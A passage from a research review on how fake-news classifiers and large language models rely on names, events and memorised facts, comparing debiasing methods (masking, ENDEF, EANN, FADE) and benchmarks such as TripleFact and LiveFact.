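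The link between changing names and falling scores is still an inference. Zhu and colleagues and Murayama and colleagues counted names but didn't measure how a fixed model responded to each one, while the studies of decay measured errors but didn't track individual names. The 2020 to 2022 editions of misinfo-general would suit a study that does both, because most of their publishers are the same and the unreliable share stays between 28% and 29%. In 2020, about 40% of the articles in the group on the Biden administration came from unreliable publishers, so "Biden" would be a sensible name to track first.

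## Can training reduce reliance on names and events?

Retraining on recent news replaces outdated associations, but it requires new labels every few months, and the new model can learn to rely on new names. Several research groups have instead changed the training method so that models rely less on names and events.

### Masking names before training

Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, compared five ways of masking the names that a recogniser finds. The simplest deletes every name, and another replaces it with a type label such as "location". The other three use Wikidata, a public database, to replace each person's name with an office or occupation. For example, "Barack Obama" in 2015 and "Donald Trump" in 2020 both become "President of the United States". This assumes that the content of false stories depends more on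 the office than on the person who holds it.

They trained BERT on each of four datasets from different years and tested it on held-out texts from the same dataset and on the other three. They also split MultiFC by date, training on 3,508 fact-checked claims from 2012 to 2015 and testing on 2,389 from 2016 to 2018. The first two columns of the table below show their average accuracies.

| Masking | Same dataset (4 tests) | Other datasets (12 tests) | Later MultiFC claims |
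|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 56.7% | 63.9% |
| Delete all names | 76.8% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| Type labels for all names | 77.4% | 59.1% | 63.9% |
| Office for people, keep other names | 77.4% | 60.2% | 66.4% |
| Office for people, delete other names | 75.6% | 59.9% | 67.1% |
| Office for people, type labels for other names | 74.7% | 57.5% | 64.4% |

Masking slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data and usually raised it on other datasets, which is expected if names help within a dataset and mislead outside it. However, most scores on other datasets are still not far above guessing. Two of the 12 tests, both on COVID-19 posts, account for about two thirds of the average gain from deleting names. The date split is a cleaner test because the type of text stays the same. The best method there gained 3.2 points, or about 76 more claims classified correctly.

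Masking prevents a model from using any name that the recogniser finds. But it leaves event terms in place, as it did for González Silot and colleagues, and a label that gives a person's office can still identify them. In the 2016 election articles, the second most common Wikidata label was "Attorney General of Arkansas", which most likely stands for Bill Clinton, who held that office in the 1970s, and a model can learn this label just as easily as his name.

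### Choosing words by matched pairs

The developer of a classifier that weighs single words can also choose which words it uses. *Improving Generalizability of Fake News Detection Methods using Propensity Score Matching* borrows a method from medical statistics to do this. For each word, a small model estimates how likely a text is to contain it, and this estimate is the text's propensity score. The method then pairs each text that contains the word with one that doesn't but has a similar score.

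Suppose "WikiLeaks" appears mostly in stories with anonymous sources. Matching compares these stories with others whose wording suggests the same kind of sourcing, so the effect of the sourcing largely cancels out. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the text with the word is fake, and c the number in which only the other text is. The standard statistic for such pairs is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

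The value is 18 for 40 and 10 pairs, and 0.08 for 26 and 24. The classifier keeps the words with the highest values.

The study trained logistic regression on political stories from PolitiFact and tested it on celebrity stories from GossipCop, then did the reverse. Choosing words by matching rather than by frequency raised ROC-AUC from 0.56 to 0.68 for the political model and from 0.63 to 0.67 for the celebrity model. The top political words changed from "trump", "obama", "senator", "donald" and "action" to "makes", "leaves", "confirmed", "nightmare" and "inside".

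Choosing words by frequency is a weak comparison because it ignores the labels. An ordinary χ² ranking without matching would have shown how much the matching contributes. The study acknowledges that matching accounts only for variables that appear in the data. If the publisher isn't recorded, words like "nightmare" may reflect the headline style of a few websites.

### A separate branch for the names

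Zhu and colleagues leave the names in the text and try to make the classifier depend on them less. Their framework, ENDEF, trains two models together. The entity branch receives only the names in an item and outputs a score, r_E. The full-text branch is an ordinary classifier that reads everything and outputs r_P. During training, ENDEF mixes the two scores:

P(fake) = σ(αr_P + (1 − α)r_E)

Here σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a sum into a probability, and α is 0.8. The training loss is the error of this mixed prediction plus 0.2 times the error of the entity branch alone. The second term makes the entity branch learn what it can from the names. At prediction time, ENDEF drops the entity branch and uses σ(r_P).

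The full-text branch gains less from learning a name if the entity branch already supplies that information. If a fake item has an r_P of 0 and its names give an r_E of 4, the mixed probability that it is fake is 0.69, and the correction to r_P is proportional to 0.8 × 0.31, or 0.25. If its names instead suggest that it is real, with an r_E of −4, the probability is 0.31 and the correction is 0.55. The full-text branch therefore learns most from items whose names suggest the wrong label.

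This does not remove the names from the full-text branch. Let n be the evidence that the names alone provide in the training data, measured on the scale of r_E, and let s be what the rest of the text adds. If both branches fitted the data perfectly, r_E would equal n and the mixture would equal n + s:

0.8r_P + 0.2n = n + s

r_P = n + 1.25s

The names would contribute as much as before, while the rest of the text would count a quarter more, so the relative weight of the names would fall by only a fifth. Real training stops before a perfect fit, so the actual reduction could be larger or smaller. Zhu and colleagues do not report testing how the finished classifier responds when a name changes.

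"Generalizing to the Future: Mitigating Entity Bias in Fake News Detection" tested whether ENDEF helps classifiers label later news more accurately. The researchers added ENDEF to five classifiers, trained them on items up to 2017 and tested them on items from 2018. The items came from GossipCop and from the Weibo posts in which "Hong Kong" and other names shifted between mostly real and mostly fake news. The researchers also tested the models on ten months of 2021 data from their own detection system, with 30,977 real and 774 fake items.

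| Classifier | Macro F1, Weibo | Macro F1, GossipCop | Live data, relative change in macro F1 | Live data, relative change in F1 for fake items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGRU (reads word by word) | 0.717 → 0.732 | 0.773 → 0.784 | +2.6% | +6.5% |
| EANN (trained to hide the year) | 0.716 → 0.737 | 0.793 → 0.794 | +0.6% | +3.3% |
| BERT | 0.760 → 0.771 | 0.787 → 0.797 | +0.6% | +1.1% |
| MDFEND (combines several networks) | 0.705 → 0.731 | 0.791 → 0.797 | +2.6% | +5.5% |
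| BERT-Emo (adds emotion measures) | 0.759 → 0.773 | 0.791 → 0.801 | +0.7% | +2.4% |

The gains are consistent but small. On Weibo, BERT's accuracy rose from 84.7% to 85.5%, or about 28 more correct answers out of 3,711. For business reasons, Zhu and colleagues published only relative changes for the live data, so a 6.5% gain could mean a rise in F1 from 0.20 to 0.21.

### Training against event labels

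EANN, short for Event Adversarial Neural Networks, dates from 2018 and tries to hide the whole event from the classifier. As *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) explains, it has three parts. A feature extractor turns an item's text and images into numbers, a detector uses them to predict "fake" or "real", and an event discriminator uses them to guess which event the item is about. *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021) describes the training as a minimax game between the extractor and the discriminator. The discriminator minimises its own error, L_event, while the extractor minimises

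L_news − λL_event

L_news is the detector's error, and λ sets how strongly training rewards the extractor for hiding the event.

The method assumes that some features reveal veracity without revealing the event. That can't be fully true if every post about an event has the same label, as with the Paul Walker tweets in Twitter15. Knowing that a tweet is "true" then rules out every event labelled "false", so the extractor has to keep some information about the event or lose accuracy.

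EANN also needs event labels, which many datasets lack. Zhu and colleagues used a text-only version with the publication year as the event label. *Learn over Past, Evolve for Future* (Hu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) did the same with BERT as the text model. This version's macro F1 averaged 0.865 over the four quarters of 2020, compared with 0.863 for ordinary BERT, and was higher only in the last quarter. Text features that don't reveal the year can still reveal events within it, so this result is weak evidence about EANN with real event labels.

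Hiding events has another drawback during breaking news. *Multimodal Emergent Fake News Detection via Meta Neural Process Networks* (2021) points out that when a few labelled posts about a new event are available, EANN can't use them to learn what is specific to that event.

### Preparing for the next quarter's topics

Hu and colleagues took almost the opposite approach and trained the model for the topics they expected to come next. Their method groups the training items into topics by similarity and counts the items on each topic in every quarter. It then forecasts the next quarter's counts by fitting a trend and a seasonal pattern, since some topics, such as college entrance exams, return every year. In training, items on topics with a high forecast get up to twice the normal weight, items on fading topics get as little as 0.3 times the normal weight, and items on unpredictable topics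 keep the normal weight.

On Chinese news from 2020, average macro F1 rose from 0.863 to 0.875, and almost two thirds of the gain came from the last quarter of the year. Three simpler schemes, which gave more weight to the latest quarter, the same quarter of earlier years, or both, did no better than ordinary training.

The forecasts predict how common a topic will be, not how often its items will be fake. If items about Hong Kong go from mostly fake to mostly real, giving more weight to the old ones will strengthen the outdated association between Hong Kong and fake news.

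The method also helped on topics absent from the training data, raising macro F1 by 1.2 points, compared with 2.3 on existing topics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can hardly forecast new topics. They suggest that lower weights on fading topics made the model more general, which is plausible, but they did not check whether the model used topic words less.

### Subtracting the event or discounting biased posts

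Two newer methods use both the text of social media posts and the network of replies. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving to the Future*, train an ordinary predictor and an event-only predictor separately. The event-only predictor is trained on the average of all posts about an event, so it can't learn from differences between those posts. Their method, FADE, then calculates

final score = ordinary score − β × event-only score

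If the ordinary score is n + s, where n is now the event's contribution, and the event-only score is n, then setting β to 1 leaves s. Subtraction can therefore remove a contribution that would remain in ENDEF, if the event-only predictor estimates that contribution correctly for an event it has never seen.

On events left out of training, FADE reached 71.8% accuracy on Twitter15 and 77.7% on Twitter16, while the best competing methods reached 59.4% and 71.3%. But FADE also trains on altered examples, and Zhang and colleagues give no results without the subtraction. The reply networks may also contain shortcuts, as Wu and Hooi found on Twitter16.

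Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2025), in *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing*, estimate how likely each training post is to be free of event bias and weight it accordingly. They trained on general posts from Twitter and tested on Weibo posts about COVID-19, then did the reverse, so both the topic and the language changed. Accuracy was 75.4% on Weibo and 69.3% on Twitter, and no competing method exceeded 63.1%. Labelling every post "fake" would have scored about 63% on both.

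These are good results, but the way the method identifies biased posts could strengthen the shortcuts it is meant to remove. It treats a post as unbiased if the current model predicts its label and reply links well. If we ignore the reply links and assume that 70% of posts are unbiased and that a biased post is equally likely to have either label, a post whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.81, and one whose correct label gets 0.1 has a weight of 0.32. A model that has started to treat "Hong Kong" as a sign of "fake" will predict true reports about Hong Kong badly. The method would discount those reports and strengthen the shortcut, whereas ENDEF would learn more from them. Gong and colleagues include the reply links partly to prevent such mistakes, but a name-swapping test would be needed to see whether that works.

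### Less reliance or better regularisation?

A higher score on later news doesn't prove that a classifier relies less on names. Regularisation, which is any training method that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, can also raise the score. ENDEF's training also deletes or masks random words and names, a common form of regularisation, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how much of the gain comes from the entity branch alone.

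In *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, a student paper at the computational linguistics conference EACL, Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) tested a regularisation method called virtual adversarial training (VAT). VAT finds the tiny change to a text's numerical representation that would most alter the model's prediction, then trains the model to keep its prediction stable under that change. It does not single out names. They applied VAT to BERT on three datasets, with about 408,000 additional articles from NELA 2019 as unlabelled text.

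VAT raised F1 on held-out articles from the same dataset by 0.7 points on average, and by 1.7 on FakeNewsNet, which includes GossipCop articles. ENDEF raised BERT's macro F1 on GossipCop by 1.0. The comparison is rough because the splits differ and VAT had extra text, but a method that does not target names can evidently produce a gain of that size. VAT lowered F1 by an average of 1.4 points on other datasets, so this kind of regularisation is a less convincing explanation for large gains across datasets, such as those from masking on COVID-19 posts.

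Kishi and colleagues also trained on NELA articles, using the publishers' ratings as labels. This raised F1 on other datasets by an average of 27 points and lowered it on the same dataset by 0.7. BERT trained on NELA alone averaged 0.744 on other datasets, slightly more than the 0.733 it averaged with the smaller datasets included. The benefit therefore came from NELA, whose many publishers make the cues of any one source less useful. Even so, the NELA model's F1 fell from 0.787 on 2019 articles to 0.613 on 2020 articles, so a large dataset did not prevent a decline when the news or the publishers changed.

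Wan and colleagues ran a more direct test of three existing debiasing methods, using the same reversal of topic and label that they used on DeBERTa. The table pools their results over the same 639 test texts.

| Detector | Correct after random training | Correct after topic-paired training |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82% | 73% |
| BERT | 79% | 56% |
| CMTR (summarises the text first) | 82% | 52% |
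| DISC (separates causal from misleading features) | 85% | 56% |
| CATCH (designed for hate speech across platforms) | 79% | 63% |

All three debiasing methods lost more accuracy than plain DeBERTa, and only CATCH clearly beat BERT after topic-paired training. None of them targets names or news events specifically, so these results are not evidence against ENDEF or EANN. Wan and colleagues propose having a language model paraphrase, summarise or neutralise every text before training and prediction. This helped against cues they had inserted, such as unusually simple or complex wording. They did not test it on the topic reversal, and a summary normally keeps the names.

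A placebo could test whether ENDEF's gain on later news comes from its handling of names. The developer would train an otherwise identical framework whose second branch receives randomly chosen ordinary words instead of names. If the gain were the same, the names would not be the reason for it. The developer could also swap names in the test items and compare the mean absolute change in the output with and without ENDEF. If ENDEF made the output change less when names were swapped, without a similar drop when ordinary words were swapped, that would be direct evidence that it reduces reliance on names.

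It would also help to report the gain separately for items whose names became associated with the opposite label, items whose names kept their association, and items without names. Reducing reliance on names should mainly help the first group and might hurt the second, while general regularisation should help all three.

### What a classifier loses without names

A name is often part of the claim. When type labels replace the names, a true report that WikiLeaks published Senator Hale's emails becomes identical to a false report that Greenpeace published them, so the classifier can't label both correctly.

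Replacing a name with an office can change the claim. Murayama and colleagues give the example of a false post from 2020 about countries asking Prime Minister Modi to lead a coronavirus task force. The Wikidata method replaced "Modi" with the code for Chief Minister of Gujarat, an office he had left in 2014. Deleting the names instead leaves a post about unnamed countries and an unnamed prime minister, which nobody could check.

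This loss may matter little for a classifier that uses only the text, since it cannot look up who published the emails. In the masking experiments, scores on familiar data fell by between one and four points. A system that searches for evidence needs the names for its queries, so a developer who masks them for the classifier should keep the original text for the search.

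## Do large language models avoid the problem?

A large language model such as GPT-4o can classify a news item from a prompt that describes the task and includes the item, without any training on labelled news. A model used this way can't learn from a particular dataset that "Hong Kong" goes with "fake", because it doesn't train on that dataset's labels. But its earlier training covered much of the web, which may include reports of the event, a fact-checker's verdict on the claim or even the dataset itself.

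Developers can also fine-tune a language model, adjusting its weights to fit labelled news, as they do with BERT. The model can then learn the same shortcuts, as GPT-2 did with the actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted. Including a few labelled examples in the prompt is an intermediate case, because the weights stay the same but the model can still pick up a cue from them.

### Twelve methods on ten datasets

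The broadest comparison of the two approaches, *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection* (Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues, March 2026), tested 12 methods on ten English datasets, including ISOT, an extended version of LIAR, and collections about COVID-19, the war in Syria and the 2019 Notre-Dame fire. It reduced all labels to "fake" and "real" and tested the trained methods in four ways. The table gives the median F1. MERMAID is a system designed to work across different kinds of news, and the last three models in the table received only a prompt.

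| Method | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on one other dataset | Trained on 200 items from each dataset | Trained on the other nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.865 | 0.535 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| MERMAID | not tested | not tested | 0.67 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Llama3-8B, prompted | 0.74 | 0.745 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Zephyr-7B, prompted | 0.645 | 0.615 | 0.62 | 0.615 |

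DeBERTa did best on familiar data but little better than guessing when it had trained on only one other dataset. Qwen's scores stayed steady largely because it was given no training data, so each column repeats nearly the same test. The last column gives the useful comparison, because neither model had trained on the dataset's labels. Qwen scored 0.77 there and DeBERTa scored 0.60.

In that test, Qwen beat DeBERTa on seven of the ten datasets. It lost on ISOT and on two datasets that count satire as "real", where a model is marked wrong for reasonably calling a satirical story fake. As in other cross-dataset tests, more than the topic changes between datasets, so the results show that DeBERTa relies heavily on something specific to each dataset, but not whether that something is topic keywords.

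The examples in a prompt seem to carry some of the same information. On ISOT, Llama3-8B scored 0.73 without examples and 0.88 with a few examples from ISOT, but only 0.63 with examples from the other datasets. The ISOT examples may have revealed the style of Reuters reports or clarified what the labels meant.

The comparison doesn't show how much of Qwen's score comes from memory. The newest texts in the ten datasets date from 2021 and Qwen3 came out in 2025, so the texts may have been in its training data. Dell’Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for this, but think the effect is small because examples from other datasets sometimes lowered the scores. This argument is weak because unhelpful examples can lower a model's score whether or not it has memorised the news.

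### Models told to judge only the text

In the Brazilian study *Too Good to Be True?*, Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo (2025) used a prompt to try to stop language models from relying on memory. They collected 92 true news texts from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC, and 92 fake ones through fact-checking sites. They gave the texts to four models from 2024: Llama 3.1-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2. They instructed the models to ignore anything they knew about the events and to consider only features such as coherence, sources, sensational language and professional style.

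The models correctly labelled 94.6% to 100% of the fake texts, but most also labelled many true texts as fake. The false positive rate was 42% for Claude and over 60% for GPT-4o and Mistral. Llama correctly labelled more than 90% of the true texts and reached 92.9% accuracy. A second prompt, with definitions and examples of different kinds of falsehood, cut Llama's accuracy to 79%.

Gambarra and colleagues describe performance as consistently low. This is hard to reconcile with Llama's first result, but it better describes how well the models located the false passages. Claude's markings closely matched the researchers' in 63% of the fake texts, and no other model's did in more than 42%. A model can evidently label a text correctly without identifying what is false in it.

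Llama's high score doesn't prove that it assessed whether the texts were true either. It may have relied on writing style, because the true texts came from professional newsrooms and the prompt asked the models to look for professional writing. It may also have used prior knowledge despite being told to ignore it. Gambarra and colleagues chose the wording of that instruction by reading the models' explanations for six texts at a time, but an explanation can leave out things that affected the answer. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models recalled economic figures even when told to respect a historical cutoff.

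Newer models are much better at detecting some fake news. In *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), GPT-4o caught 10% of the fake articles that an AI had written from a direct prompt, while GPT-5.1, from November 2025, caught 73%. On articles that misrepresented only minor facts, the figures were 2% and 49%. These rates cover only fake articles, so a model that labeled more articles as fake, whether or not they were, would also score higher. None of the news tests described here includes a model released in 2026, so their scores probably understate what current models can do.

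### How to tell memory from assessment

The simplest test compares accuracy on events before and after a model's training cutoff. If accuracy is lower on the later events, the model may have relied on memory for the earlier ones. But the later claims may also be harder, so it helps to compare two models on the same claims, as with temporal splits.

Suppose one model's training data ends in 2023 and another's in 2025. They score 70% and 75% on claims from 2022, and 55% and 72% on claims from 2024. The newer model leads by 5 percentage points on the 2022 claims, when both models' training data could cover the events, and by 17 points on the 2024 claims, when only its own could. About 12 points of the larger lead therefore probably come from training on later text, which may have included reports of the events or the fact-checks themselves. Such text would help a model classify old rumours but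 not breaking news.

The date test can fail in several ways. *Reading or Remembering?* points out that the effective cutoff often differs from the one a company reports, and that a model's default answers can suit one era better than another. Accuracy also doesn't always fall after the cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) found no drop on mathematics and physics questions spanning 26 months.

For news, the most relevant problem is that new events can belong to old topics. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested a model on 800 AI-generated false claims about events after the model's cutoff. For events such as the Paris Olympics and the Baltimore bridge collapse, the model reported no basis for judging 55% to 63% of the claims. For the 2024 World Economic Forum, a frequent subject of older conspiracy theories, the share was only 17%. These self-reports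 may be wrong, but they suggest how a prompted model could use a topic as a shortcut. A model that rejected every story about the Forum would be right about all these false claims but wrong about any true ones.

The other main test is to change the names. Swapping one real name for another can make a true claim false, as with WikiLeaks and Greenpeace, so researchers often use invented names. A claim about an invented person is neither true nor false on its own, so the test has a clear right answer only if the prompt includes evidence. For example, if the evidence states that Senator Hale opposed a bill, the claim that he supported it is false, and it stays false when both texts call him Senator Orvane.

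Unfamiliar names might also make a text harder to process. *DERELAB* (2026) tested this with seven models on reasoning problems that were identical except for the names. Real names did not reliably help or hurt overall, but they helped all seven models on one type of problem. A small drop in performance when invented names replace real ones is therefore weak evidence that a model relied on memory.

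### TripleFact

*TripleFact* (Xu and Yan, ACL 2025) is a three-part benchmark that combines new claims with invented names. Xu and Yan used it to test 17 models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families, all released by early 2025.

For the first, one author wrote true and false news statements in the style of PolitiFact's, and the other checked them. They kept 100 of each. The false statements, such as one reporting that Russia and Ukraine had signed a peace treaty in 2024, were meant to fool language models. The score is F1.

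The second part used live claims. Every six hours for a week, a program collected posts on trending topics from X, and GPT-4o mini turned them into 157 claims. The tested model received each claim with the top ten pages from a Google search, and had to label the claim and cite the pages it used. Fact-checking organisations provided the correct labels several days later. The score is the share of claims the model labelled correctly multiplied by the share of answers that cited at least three pages.

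The third part took statements from LIAR2, an updated version of LIAR, and replaced the names with invented ones. "Trump" became "Wannetta", and a short context explained that Wannetta is an American politician. Xu and Yan then calculated

change = accuracy with invented names − accuracy with original names

total = (1 + change) × (handmade score + live score) / 2

For o1-preview, the total is (1 − 0.012) × (0.718 + 0.878) / 2, or 0.788, the highest of all the models.

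| Model | Handmade items | Live claims | Accuracy with invented names | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.718 | 0.878 | 0.327 | −0.012 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.652 | 0.803 | 0.332 | −0.021 | 0.712 |
| GPT-4o | 0.575 | 0.733 | 0.339 | +0.030 | 0.674 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.558 | 0.714 | 0.341 | −0.021 | 0.623 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.455 | 0.540 | 0.312 | −0.098 | 0.449 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.317 | 0.248 | 0.136 | −0.087 | 0.258 |

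Xu and Yan interpret a drop in accuracy with invented names as reliance on memorised names. Ten models lost accuracy and seven gained, with an average loss of 1.5 percentage points. Only the two Llama models at the bottom of the table lost more than five points. These small losses are not very reassuring, because the models had little accuracy to lose. LIAR2 has six grades of truth, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 16.7%, as *DCR* (2025) notes. No model got more than 35% right with invented names.

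The third part also omits evidence. The context explains who Wannetta is but not what she did, so the original PolitiFact grade no longer has a factual basis. A model would lose accuracy here whether it knew the facts about Trump, had memorised PolitiFact's verdict or distrusted every statement about him, and the score can't distinguish these cases. The topic is also often still clear. In one example, "COVID-19 vaccine" became "Zeta-19 vaccine" in a claim about sudden deaths, which is still easy to recognise as a vaccine rumour.

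In a second experiment, Xu and Yan fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on test items with their labels. In the most heavily contaminated version, the live score rose from 0.62 to 0.85 and the handmade score from 0.40 to 0.52. The change with invented names fell from +0.03 to −0.18, so the name test can detect memorised labels. The abstract's claim that contamination inflates performance by up to 23% refers to this deliberate training on the answers, not to how much ordinary models gain from memory.

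The total rose only from 0.53 to 0.56 because the penalty from the third part roughly cancelled the gains in the other two. Xu and Yan take this stability as a sign that the total resists contamination, but a model that had memorised only the handmade items would incur no such penalty, and its total would rise.

### New events with invented names

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a successor to TripleFact, fixes the problem of missing evidence. The researchers collected 737 news events from November 2025, used a language model to write 4,392 claims about them, and then checked the claims. Each claim is real, fake or ambiguous and comes with dated search results. For the name test, they changed the names in the claims and the evidence together, so the correct answer stayed the same.

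The researchers tested ordinary models and copies they had fine-tuned on the correct answers. The table gives accuracy with evidence from up to three days after the event.

| Model | Original names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 77.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on the answers | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the answers | 96.5% | 82.7% |

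The ordinary versions of both models came out before November 2025, so they could not have memorised these events. Qwen still lost 5.6 points when the names changed. Older associations with the names, useful background knowledge or the strangeness of the new names could explain this drop. Swapping in other familiar names would help separate these explanations.

With invented names, the copies trained on the answers lost about 14 or 15 points, but the test didn't detect most of what they had memorised. The trained Llama still scored 34 points higher than the ordinary one, probably because it had also memorised the rest of the wording. A small drop after a name change therefore doesn't show that a model has memorised little.

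Xu and colleagues also report how often changing a name changed the prediction. Their figure for the ordinary Qwen model is 1.5%, which can't be right, because the reported drop in accuracy is larger, and accuracy can't fall by more than the share of predictions that change.

### What retrieved evidence changes

Evidence gives a model something to compare with the claim. In LiveFact, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 51.9% with evidence from at least three days before the event to 81.0% with evidence up to three days after it. But some models give a verdict even when the evidence doesn't support one. When Xu and colleagues graded the models on what the early evidence alone could settle, "ambiguous" was the right answer for 84% of the claims. Llama-3.3-70B was right only 23.7% of the time, so most of its verdicts must have rested on something else, such as the wording of the claim or associations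 with its subject.

A model's accuracy also depends on the kind of evidence it receives. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models could reproduce PolitiFact's six grades for about 6,100 claims. Without search, the standard models had a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50. With summaries of PolitiFact articles instead, the best models reached about 0.9.

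These gains come largely from finding an existing answer. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six supplied 98% of the time. With web search, GPT-4o linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. Looking up the article is a sensible way to check an old claim, but no such article exists for a new one. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news. The models' low scores without search suggest that they had not reliably memorised PolitiFact's grades, although many of the articles were online before the models' cutoffs.

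A name or topic could still affect a system with search in two places. The first is which pages the system finds. If a model associates "WikiLeaks" with hoaxes, it might search for "WikiLeaks emails debunked" and find mostly rebuttals. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) tested something similar by having Llama 3.1 write a supporting, refuting or neutral text about each claim and using that text for the search. About half of the retrieved evidence was unique to each version, yet the final verdicts remained fairly stable. The model sometimes refused to write a supporting text for a claim it judged false, which biased the search against that claim. However, the study varied the stance of the text, not the names in the claim.

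Second, a topic word could affect how the model uses the evidence. On the day of the event, GPT-5.2 gave no answer for 83 of LiveFact's 1,390 fake claims. Xu and colleagues attribute this to safety filters reacting to words such as names of conflict zones and political leaders. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing those words.

LiveFact's name test covers only the verdict, because the search results were already fixed, and Xu and colleagues published its results for only three small open models. None of these studies changed a name before the search and then traced the effect through to the verdict. A researcher could do this by replacing "WikiLeaks" in the claim with a description of the website and comparing the pages the system retrieves. Giving the model the same pages with both versions of the claim would then show whether the name also affects the verdict directly.
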